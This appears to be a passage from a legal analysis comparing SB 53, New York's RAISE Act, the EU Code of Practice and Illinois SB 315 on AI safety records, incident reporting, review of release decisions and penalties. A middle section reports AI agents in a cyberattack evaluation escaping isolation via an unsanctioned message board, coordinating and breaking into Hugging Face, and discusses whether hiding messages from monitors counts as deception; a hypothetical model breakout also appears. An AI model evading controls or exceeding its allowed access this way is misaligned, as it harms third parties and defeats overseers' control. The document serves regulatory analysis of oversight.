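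The second lets a reader judge whether the reason makes sense and how much is missing. The first probably falls short, because the company could say more about the removed material without revealing it. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires the company to send the state the complete text, so officials reading the published document see the same gaps as everyone else.

The Code reverses this arrangement: the AI Office receives almost unredacted documents, while the public may receive nothing. Measure 10.2 might otherwise require a signatory to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports, but it need not publish a summary of a Model Report if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed, or a summary of its framework if all its models do. When a signatory does publish a summary, it can leave out sensitive commercial information without marking or justifying the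 removal, which the states would require.

### How long the records last

Retention rules help ensure that confidential records still exist when someone asks for them. The two state acts have identical retention rules, and the Code's are broader.

| Record | Minimum retention |
|---|---|
| Text redacted from documents published under SB 53 or the RAISE Act | Five years |
| Assessments behind the states' internal-use summaries | No period stated |
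| The Code's documentation of a model's architecture, integration into other systems, evaluations and safeguards | Ten years after the model goes on the market |
| The Code's documentation of serious incidents | Five years from the incident or from the date of the document, whichever is later |
| Key decisions and justifications of methods under the Code | No separate period stated |

SB 53's retention rule covers only a narrow category of text. If the biology company deletes a paragraph from its published framework, it must keep the paragraph for five years. But the law has no express rule on how long the company must keep the test data behind its internal-use summary, or staff emails about that data.

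The Code's ten-year retention period starts when a model goes on the market, so it has no obvious starting point for a model that the company never releases. It is also unclear whether the period covers records of a company's key decisions, because the retention rule follows the list of technical documentation but comes before the duty to track decisions. A signatory might conclude that it must keep a description of its safeguards for ten years but may discard the record of why it chose them much sooner. Clearer wording would have ruled out this reading, which makes little sense given the Code's purpose.

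### Keeping track of decisions under Measure 10.1

Measure 10.1 is the Code's main rule on recording decisions that don't have to appear in any report. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their work on systemic risk. If they rely on a particular method to comply, such as a state-of-the-art test, they must also keep track of their justifications for choosing it.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra very likely counts as a key decision, so the AI Office could ask about it even though no Model Report was due. But the measure expressly requires a justification only for methods. An entry reading "September 25: release cancelled" would arguably keep track of the decision without explaining it. The measure's purpose favours recording the reasons too, because such an entry would hardly help the AI Office judge how the company had managed the risk.

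Signatories do not have to keep this material in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. This saves staff from copying every decision into a central file. It may also preserve better evidence, because engineers' working notes are often more candid than a document written for a regulator. However, a company might wrongly assume that it can also wait to create the records. If its chat system deletes messages after 90 days and nobody took minutes, it will have no records to compile when the AI Office asks.

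According to the Code's recitals, information relevant to a serious incident is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company learns what happened, so signatories have to document it beforehand. The same reasoning applies to decisions, which may survive only in the memories of people who have since left the company.

A record made at the time is also more reliable than one written afterwards, because its author doesn't know how things will turn out. Suppose the biology company plans to test its successor with the filters switched off, on a network with no access to the internet. A manager writes:

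> We will run the test for four days. Two reviewers think the isolation will hold. The third puts the chance of a breakout at 5% and wants someone to watch overnight. We decided against this because the night team is busy with another model.

The model breaks out on the second night. A month later, the company explains:

> We reviewed the isolation carefully before the test and considered the chance of a breakout remote.

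The later account may be honest, since many people would call a 5% chance remote. But it leaves out the disagreement, the proposed night watch and the reason for rejecting it, which a reviewer would most want to know. The person compiling the account knows which facts have become embarrassing. Even someone who means to be fair will find it hard to remember how likely the breakout seemed before it happened.

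American courts recognise part of this difference. The rule against hearsay exempts routine business records, but only if they were made at or near the time of the event. Staff can still write a misleading note, particularly if they expect a lawsuit, but they cannot adapt it to a later accident if the company preserves the original version and its date.

Later accounts are also useful, because only an investigation could show which weakness the model found. The manager could not have known that on the first day. A reviewer needs the investigation to learn what went wrong and the earlier note to judge whether the company should have foreseen it.

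### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Narayan explains that most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face.

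METR's independent investigation, published on August 26, 2026, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same month, the attack ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

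Before the attack, someone at OpenAI must have made, or failed to make, decisions about running the research model as a large group of agents, switching off the safeguards, treating the isolation as adequate, how closely staff would watch the test, and when they would stop it. Switching off the safeguards is easy to justify in principle, because a model that refuses every request reveals little about what it could do. But isolation is much more important when the safeguards are off.

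SB 53 did not specifically require OpenAI to record any of these decisions, or to check the isolation unless its framework promised a check. But OpenAI promised in its Frontier Governance Framework to document why it accepts a model's risks. If that promise covers evaluations of unreleased models, there should be a document from before July 11, which may or may not discuss a breakout.

Whether an evaluation counts as "internal use" is also unclear, because SB 53 does not define the term. The law's definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately, so a company could argue that testing is part of development and that it need not report the risks of testing to OES. Treating tests as internal use is more sensible, since 1,200 agents with their safeguards off are at least as dangerous during a test as they would be while writing software.

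The Code covers these decisions more directly, because the evaluation was part of assessing risk. Under Measure 10.1, OpenAI should be able to produce a detailed description of the evaluation and a record of the key decisions behind it, which would almost certainly include the choice to rely on the isolation. The Commission could not yet enforce a request for such records when the attack took place, but it gained that power on August 2.

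The agents' messages are a very large record made at the time. They show what the agents did and some of their reasoning, but they cannot show why OpenAI's staff expected the isolation to hold, or whether anyone had suggested stopping the test sooner.

### Whether it was a critical safety incident

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to OES. It recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
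- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but a break-in at a platform for sharing models is unlikely to have injured anyone. The conduct fits the category for catastrophic risk, which covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. However, the definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An attorney general could argue that any harm from this kind of risk is enough, but the more natural reading is that the risk has materialised only when harm on that scale occurs.

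The remaining possibility is deception. The agents got around OpenAI's isolation, which was one of its controls. SB 53 excludes deception within an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed this evaluation to measure hacking, not whether the agents would deceive the company. The agents also escaped the test and made a coordinated attack on a real company, which seems good evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

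Whether the agents used "deceptive techniques" is harder to decide, because SB 53 does not define the phrase. The Code's glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including by undermining oversight. The agents' behaviour would qualify if they disguised their messages or hid the board from OpenAI's monitors. If they only used a channel that nobody was watching, they did little to create OpenAI's false belief that they were isolated. In that case, OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the break-in. Outsiders cannot settle the matter by asking OES for a report, because incident reports are also exempt from the public records law.

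The definition determines whether a deadline applies. If the break-in qualified and OpenAI discovered this on July 20, it had 15 days, until August 4, to tell OES. New York will use almost the same definition from January 2027 but allow only 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough information to reasonably believe one has. With the same discovery date, New York's deadline would have been July 23 at the latest. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

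The Code's reporting rules fit the break-in better. They cover serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including cyberattacks, without requiring injury or deception. A signatory must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved, so the deadline here would have been July 25. The rules apply throughout a model's life, so they should also cover an unreleased model. The initial report must describe the chain of events. The final report, due within 60 days after the incident is resolved, must add an analysis of the causes and of any safeguards that failed.

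California could adopt a similar test and require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outsider's computer. Developers would then have to report some trivial cases, such as an agent that guesses a password and opens an empty folder, and OES would have more reports to read. But a developer in OpenAI's position would not first have to decide whether its agents had deceived it.

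## How closely a reviewer can examine a company's reasons

Records of a safety decision are useful only if somebody can test them. A reviewer might be an official, a judge or an outside expert, and could ask five questions about a company's reasons, from the weakest test to the strongest:

1. Is there a document with the required contents?
2. Is it true?
3. Does the decision match the company's own framework?
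4. Does the conclusion follow from the evidence?
5. Was the decision reasonable?

The stronger questions are harder for a reviewer to answer. Anyone can check whether a company has posted a transparency report on its website, but an investigator needs internal records to find out whether the report is true. A reviewer has to understand the tests to judge whether the company's conclusion follows from their results. To judge whether the decision was reasonable, the reviewer must also decide how much risk the model's benefits justify.

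### What the state laws allow

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document". The act lists what a transparency report must contain, so a blank report would not comply. A report that accurately summarises test results complies even if those results are alarming.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, and a developer could break it in a blog post or an interview. Only large developers are also barred from making such statements about how they have followed their frameworks, and only they face the act's civil penalty.

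A company's stated reason may be false. For example, "We released the model because nobody could defeat its filters" is false if a tester defeated them. "We judge the risk acceptable" is harder to challenge because it is an opinion, which the company may sincerely hold. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a company's statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about how they formed it. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same logic, a developer that called a risk acceptable without testing for it might mislead the public. California's courts do not have to follow a securities case when they interpret SB 53, but they might find it persuasive.

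The good-faith exception protects a sincere statement only if it was also "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose the company with the biology model says its filters block 99% of dangerous requests, then discovers that a software error had inflated the figure. If nobody had reason to suspect the error, the exception should apply. If an engineer had reported it two weeks earlier and her manager had ignored the message, the statement was hardly reasonable, even if the company was sincere.

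To apply the exception, a court would have to examine the evidence the company had when it made the statement, which comes close to asking whether the company's conclusion followed from that evidence. But the court would consider this only if the statement was false or misleading, and it would be judging the statement, not the release. A company can largely avoid this scrutiny by saying less about its reasoning.

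A court can also compare the company's conduct with its framework. This is usually a question of fact, but if the company promised "appropriate" or "proportionate" safeguards, the court might have to decide whether its safeguards were reasonable. A company that chose loose wording to avoid scrutiny could then face the most demanding review. The company would argue that the clause left the judgment to it, and words such as "once we are satisfied" would support that reading. The RAISE Act has the same structure as SB 53, so reviewers in New York would face the same limits.

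### What the Code allows

The Code requires risk tiers, safety margins, safeguards and many other things to be "appropriate". Its glossary, in the text by Samwald and colleagues, defines the word as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. This is an objective standard, so the AI Office can ask whether a margin of two points suits the risk even if the signatory sincerely believes it is enough.

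The definition may also protect companies. EU courts decide whether a public measure is proportionate by asking whether it is suitable and necessary, and a signatory could argue that a second set of filters is unnecessary if the first already works.

Signatories must send the AI Office random samples from their tests to "facilitate independent interpretation" of the results. This implies that the AI Office is allowed to form its own view of what the evidence shows.

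The Code is less clear about who makes the final decision on a release, because the company determines whether the risks are acceptable. The AI Office could argue that a determination based on inappropriate criteria does not count. The Code also states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act, so the AI Office could separately ask whether the company has mitigated the risk as Article 55 requires.

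| Question | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a document with the required contents? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it true? | Yes, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | Yes, by implication |
| Does the decision match the framework? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the conclusion follow from the evidence? | Only indirectly, when a statement may be false or misleading | Yes |
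| Was the decision reasonable? | Only if the framework promises something that depends on it | Yes for criteria, margins and safeguards; arguable for the final decision |

### Tests that courts apply to public bodies

Courts have long reviewed other people's decisions without making those decisions themselves. Three of their best-known tests come from *SEC v. Chenery*, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* and Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. All three tests bind public bodies, not private companies.

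*Chenery* (1943) concerned managers of a utility company who had bought preferred shares while the company was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other shareholders, relying on rules that courts had developed for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that those rules did not forbid the purchases. The SEC's lawyers then defended the order with arguments from the agency's experience, but the Court would not consider those arguments because it could uphold the order only on the grounds the SEC had given when it issued the order. The SEC reconsidered, reached the same result for better reasons, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947.

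*State Farm* (1983) concerned the quality of an agency's reasoning. The federal road safety agency had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, then dropped the requirement before it took effect. It argued that nearly all manufacturers would choose detachable belts, so it could not be confident that the rule would save many lives. The Court held that this did not justify dropping the rule, because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone and had too quickly dismissed the likelihood that many people would leave automatic belts attached. An agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", although a court may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's. In 1984 the government brought the requirement back in modified form.

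Article 296 requires EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. A clear statement of reasons can satisfy this duty even if the reasons are wrong, because EU courts treat their soundness as a separate question. A correct decision is still defective if the institution doesn't explain it. On complex technical or economic questions, the courts usually ask whether the institution made a manifest error.

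*Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) shows how demanding that test can be. The Commission had blocked a merger between a maker of drinks cartons and a maker of bottling machines because it predicted that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for bottling equipment. The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission. It accepted that the Commission had some discretion, but held that judges must check whether the evidence was accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it could support the conclusion. A reviewer could apply much the same checks to an AI company's forecast of how people will misuse a model.

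Companies do not have to meet these tests when they release a model. Public bodies must explain their decisions because the law gives them power over other people, but a company can usually keep its reasons for a product decision private. The tests affect AI companies only where a statute or the Code imposes something similar.

The Code comes closest to the *Chenery* rule, which stops an agency from defending a decision with new reasons, because with a Model Report on file, the AI Office can see if a company later changes its reasons for a release. But neither the Code nor SB 53 stops the company from defending the release with the new reasons.

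These duties do bind the regulators. If the Commission restricted a model because it considered the company's safety margin too small, Article 296 would require it to explain why, and the company could challenge the decision in court. *Chenery* and *State Farm* concern federal agencies, but state courts apply comparable tests to state agencies such as DIGIT.

### Tests that courts apply to company directors

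When shareholders sue over a board's decision, courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, apply the business judgment rule. They presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed the decision served the company. Shareholders who cannot rebut this presumption usually lose, however badly the decision turned out.

The rule gives less protection to careless decision-making. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without studying what the company was worth. A file full of studies therefore helps protect directors even if they make a poor choice.

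*In re Caremark* (1996) concerned directors' failure to prevent misconduct at a health-care company, which had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referrals. The Delaware Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. They are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure to do so, and most claims fail. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), however, the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had been linked to three deaths. The shareholders had plausibly claimed that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

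SB 53 legally requires a company to follow its framework, so directors of a Delaware company who never asked whether staff were following it could face a *Caremark* claim. Directors who received regular reports, discussed them and approved a dangerous release would face much less risk of liability. Both doctrines mainly protect the company and its shareholders, and neither gives the public a way to challenge the release.

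### One justification under all five questions

Suppose the company with the biology model publishes this explanation alongside the other information that the state laws require:

> The model scored 62% on our laboratory test, below our 70% tier. Two outside teams each attacked the filters for 100 hours, and we have closed the gap they found. We therefore judge the remaining risk acceptable and are releasing the model to the public.

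The document has enough content for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would already fail as the explanation in a Model Report, because it includes no safety margin and doesn't state the conditions under which its reasoning would stop holding.

The sentence also appears to be true. The figures are accurate, the gap is closed, and management believes the conclusion. The attorney general could argue that "closed the gap" misleads readers because the company expects testers to find other gaps, but the company does not claim there are none. The decision also matches the framework's tier and its 100-hour rule.

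The justification fails when a reviewer asks whether the conclusion follows. The conclusion depends on two assumptions the company has not defended, that 62% is close to the most the model can achieve and that the next gap will be hard to find. The company's own records cast doubt on the first, since its last three models all scored higher after further testing. As in *State Farm*, the explanation leaves out an important part of the problem.

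A decision can be reasonable even when the company's reasoning is poor. On the same evidence, releasing the model only to vetted laboratories might be sensible, and the company, like the SEC in *Chenery*, would need better reasons but not a different decision. A public release is much harder to defend, because the model may belong in a higher tier and somebody will probably defeat the filters again. Yet California's attorney general would probably have no case, despite the poor reasoning.

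### When review becomes approval

People who favour closer review can point to this example. If a reviewer may check only whether the explanation is complete, accurate and consistent with the framework, the company can satisfy the law without examining its weakest assumption.

The objection is that a regulator who can reject a company's reasoning can end up making the company's decisions. Suppose the company proposes a margin of 7 points, then 9.8, and the AI Office rejects both as inadequate before accepting 11. The company formally chose the margin, but the AI Office in effect set it, without publishing a rule that other companies could read or challenge. Because withdrawing a popular model is expensive, companies would soon ask for the AI Office's opinion before every important release, and the duty to give reasons would then work like a licensing requirement.

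Close review can also distort decisions. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that strict court review helped push the road safety agency away from writing standards and towards recalls, which were easier to defend. An AI company could similarly rely on a familiar test because a reviewer will accept it, even when a newer test would reveal more about the model.

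A reviewer can reduce these problems by identifying a missing step in the company's reasoning and leaving the company to supply it. For example, the reviewer might object that the company's last three models improved after testing and that it has not allowed for this. The company could respond in several ways, including a larger margin, more testing or a narrower release, whereas an instruction to wait three months would leave it no such choice. If the reviewer will accept only one answer, as in the dispute over the margin, the objection is in effect an instruction too. Publishing objections, without sensitive details, would at least let other companies see the standard and criticise it.

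It seems worth letting a reviewer check whether a company's conclusion follows from its reasons, despite the risk of some interference, especially for models near a dangerous threshold. The case for letting the reviewer overrule a well-reasoned decision is weaker, because informed people can disagree about how much risk is worth taking. If society does not want companies to decide that, a published limit on risk would be fairer than case-by-case objections to their reasons.

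### Constitutional limits on making companies explain themselves

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. The outcome of a challenge depends heavily on which of three standards a court applies, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive this test.
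- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, a law must directly advance a substantial interest and require no more than necessary.
- The most lenient standard, from a case called *Zauderer*, covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial".

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny to a state reporting law. The law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and other contested categories, and how they dealt with such content. Judge Milan Smith accepted that a platform's existing policies may be commercial speech, but held that its "opinions about and reasons for those policies are different in character and kind". The court blocked the provisions about those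 categories.

This reasoning makes any duty to give reasons harder to defend. As a less intrusive alternative, Smith suggested that a state might require a company to disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining why it removed them. He did not decide whether that would be constitutional. A comparable AI law would require a company to disclose test results and sample outputs, but not its reasons for release.

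A month earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit had blocked a requirement for platforms to report on the risk of exposing children to harmful content. According to AEI, a think tank, the court objected that the requirement made businesses act as "censors for the State". SB 53 also requires companies to report on risks and safeguards, but the risks it covers are weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not exposure to lawful speech.

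A ruling on climate disclosure may matter more. On November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It held that the state probably violated the Constitution by also requiring companies to report emissions by suppliers and customers and to publish reports on climate-related financial risk. The risk reports called for "predictive, subjective, and potentially ideological judgments", according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish them every two years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). One judge dissented in part and would have blocked the emissions reports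 too.

An assessment of catastrophic risk from AI is also predictive and partly subjective. California could answer that a filter against dangerous biology questions is a feature of a company's own product, whereas climate risk depends on the whole world economy. It could add that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. The company might reply that the state's definition of catastrophic risk makes the company adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to avoid such framing and ask for facts instead of judgments.

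The first major case about AI disclosure concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued to block the law, and on March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the summaries help people choose between models and so probably count as commercial speech. He applied intermediate scrutiny and warned that xAI might still win as the case developed.

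The Ninth Circuit's judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position at the appeal hearing on November 18, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warned that a win for xAI on broad grounds could threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A win for California would settle less, because a summary of training data is mostly factual, unlike a risk assessment.

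Some parts of SB 53 are more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than others. The ban on false statements is probably the safest, because it does not force a company to say anything and states have long been able to punish misleading commercial speech. Requiring a company to disclose release dates and test scores is similar to requiring it to disclose its own emissions figures. The requirement to summarize risk assessments is more vulnerable, and the duty to justify a changed framework is especially vulnerable because it directly requires a company to give reasons for its policy. SB 53 is severable, so a court could strike down that duty and leave the rest in force.

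The First Amendment does not limit the EU, but an American legislature that copied Measure 7.2 and made the reasons public would invite the argument that succeeded in *X Corp.* It could instead require the underlying evidence, such as random test samples, the hours that outsiders spent attacking the filters, and the scores of earlier models before and after further testing. Reviewers could then judge whether the evidence supported a release, but they would not know whether the company had released the model because of that evidence or for some other reason.

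## Who reviews the documents and what they can impose

SB 53 assigns no one to read a company's framework. The company publishes its framework and transparency reports on its website, and the act relies on outsiders to notice problems and on the attorney general to sue. New York and the EU have each assigned an office to supervise AI developers, but only the EU's office can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a dangerous model.

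### California's emergency office and attorney general

OES coordinates California's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Under AGORA's copy of SB 53, it receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public, and the confidential summaries on internal use. It must review developers' incident reports and may review those from the public, but the act does not require it to review the internal-use summaries.

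SB 53 gives OES no power to demand the assessment behind a summary, inspect a model or impose a penalty. If an official doubted the biology company's claim that its controls "remained adequate" and asked for the test results, the company could refuse.

The act does not charge developers a fee to fund this work or require OES to hire AI specialists. OES has at least one, Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report. In that report, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

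Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalty. The act adds no new way to obtain documents, but he can already issue subpoenas when investigating possible violations of state law. He could therefore get the test results, minutes and messages that OES cannot. He would first need a reason to investigate, and he has many other industries to police.

SB 53 does not mention court orders to stop a release. Because it preserves existing remedies, the attorney general might seek such an order under California's unfair competition law, which lets him ask a court to halt unlawful business practices. The company would probably answer that the legislature chose a fine as the remedy. Even if the attorney general won, the court would be enforcing the company's framework, not finding that the model was too dangerous to release.

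From January 1, 2027, OES must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for the employee reports he has reviewed. Both must anonymise and aggregate the information. That will be difficult because there are so few large developers that a reader may be able to guess which company a single incident concerns.

### New York's new offices

DIGIT has more resources and more control over its own work. Developers' fees fund it, and it can issue rules and must publish an annual report on AI safety, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Its parent department supervises banks and insurers, so the department's staff have experience with confidential filings from companies reluctant to disclose information.

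DIGIT receives registrations, incident reports and the quarterly summaries on internal use, but it can impose only small penalties itself. The National Law Review describes a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, for failing to file a registration statement or giving false information in one. A company that refused to register for a year would owe $365,000. DIGIT needs the attorney general to seek larger penalties, for instance when a company breaks its framework.

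According to the state university system (SUNY, 2026), the research centre at Binghamton University began with $30 million from private donors and $25 million from the state. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks. Its researchers may be better placed than either state's lawyers to judge whether a company's conclusion follows from its evidence. They could point out, for example, that the biology model's score of 62% would probably rise above the 70% tier with further testing. They would need the scores of the company's earlier models to show this, but the centre depends on what companies disclose.

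On November 17, 2026, six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the unit will pursue violations of the act and other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in the office and propose policy. James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead the unit, which was still hiring at the time of the announcement.

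These offices may soon have many more documents to review. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations today, but analysts cited in a law-firm article on Mondaq expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office receives the most complete documents, including the reasons for releasing a model. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to test those reasons. The AI Act gives the formal powers to the Commission, which acts through the AI Office. These powers also apply to companies that did not sign the Code.

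Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission require a company to provide documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the company has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can demand access to the model through an interface or to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which may lead to an evaluation. Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the company comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores the request can be fined.

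Suppose the biology company defends a safety margin of 7 points. The AI Office could ask for the scores of the company's earlier models before and after further testing. If the company answered evasively, outside experts could test the new model for two weeks. If they raised its score to 73%, the Commission could press the company to limit access to vetted laboratories. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not give officials the power to test a model or restrict its release.

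The Code is voluntary, so the Commission cannot fine a company just for breaking it. The Commission would have to show that the company intentionally or negligently broke the Act, for example by failing to mitigate a systemic risk as Article 55 requires. It can also fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading information or refusing access to a model. When it sets a fine, it must take into account commitments the company made under the Code.

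### What the penalties would cost

In California the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For any company above the $500 million threshold, one California penalty is always less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue:

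$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2%

The share falls as the company grows. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

| Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York, one later violation | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| EU | About 3% | 3%, or $600 million |

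Suppose a two-week delay for more testing would cost the biology company $20 million in sales. If it breaks its framework to avoid the delay, it is still $19 million ahead after paying California's maximum penalty for one violation. The risk of an EU fine could cancel that gain. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, a one-in-thirty chance of a $600 million fine has an expected cost of $20 million. The Commission would probably reserve fines that large for very serious cases, so the actual deterrent is weaker.

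State penalties could also add up, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act explains how to count violations. If two outside teams each stopped after 80 of the promised 100 hours, the attorney general might count two violations, and a third if the company claimed that both had finished. It would be harder to justify counting each day the model stayed on the market as a separate violation. New York's registration penalty expressly accrues daily, which suggests that the legislature would have said so if it had wanted other penalties to accrue daily too.

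If a lawsuit brings a company's internal records into court, the disclosure could hurt the company more than the penalty. Customers and investors would learn who had objected to a release and why managers had overruled the objections.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring outside audits under SB 315. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate passed it 52 to 5, and the governor signed it on July 6, 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the bill.

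The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) closely follows SB 53 on frameworks and transparency reports. It also requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises or may restrict notes and copies.

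The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large developers must file a disclosure statement from that date. It sets a 2028 date only for frameworks and audits. An audit becomes due from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections have no date of their own, so they should begin when the act takes effect. Published summaries disagree about when the duties begin, and the National Law Review lists these three as starting on January 1, 2028.

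The auditor mainly checks compliance. The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks, disclosures and public statements, and explain any material deviation "and its rationale". If one of the biology company's teams had stopped after 80 hours, the auditor would have to record the shortfall and the reason for it.

Gallagher's objection that an audit adds little when the framework is weak applies here, because an auditor could report full compliance even if the company had made no allowance for errors in its tests. The auditor could question the company's reasoning more directly if a public statement about the risk was misleading. The audit report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have enough authority, so an auditor could criticise a company whose head of safety had no power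 to delay a release.

The company chooses and pays its auditor. The act bars each from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits payments that depend on the audit's findings, but an auditor who wants the same contract next year still has a reason to report favorably. Publication offers some protection. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. After a critical audit, the attorney general would still have to sue to obtain a penalty. Illinois caps penalties at the same $1 million and $3 million as New York, and a company can also be liable for failing to have an audit.

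### Voluntary verifiers in California and a proposal in New York

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. One of them, SB 813, gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks and choosing how to assess them (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider the auditors' technical skills and independence, and develop procedures for suspending those that fall short.

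These verifiers could examine reasoning more closely than an Illinois auditor. An analysis for the California State Assembly described them as "super-auditors" able to judge whether a model goes beyond minimum legal requirements. For example, a verifier could tell the biology company that its test was sound but its margin was too small. SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier, but it offers a modest incentive to do so. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

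The other bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. It does not specify whether auditors judge a company's adherence to its framework or its reasoning. SB 53 requires no audit, so the registry alone will not lead to outside checks of a company's framework, but it could help developers find qualified auditors for Illinois.

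New York lawmakers have also proposed a bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, that would require annual outside safety audits, quarterly reports on research carried out by AI and a senior officer's certification of the company's filings, PYMNTS reported. The bill would extend to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, whatever its revenue.

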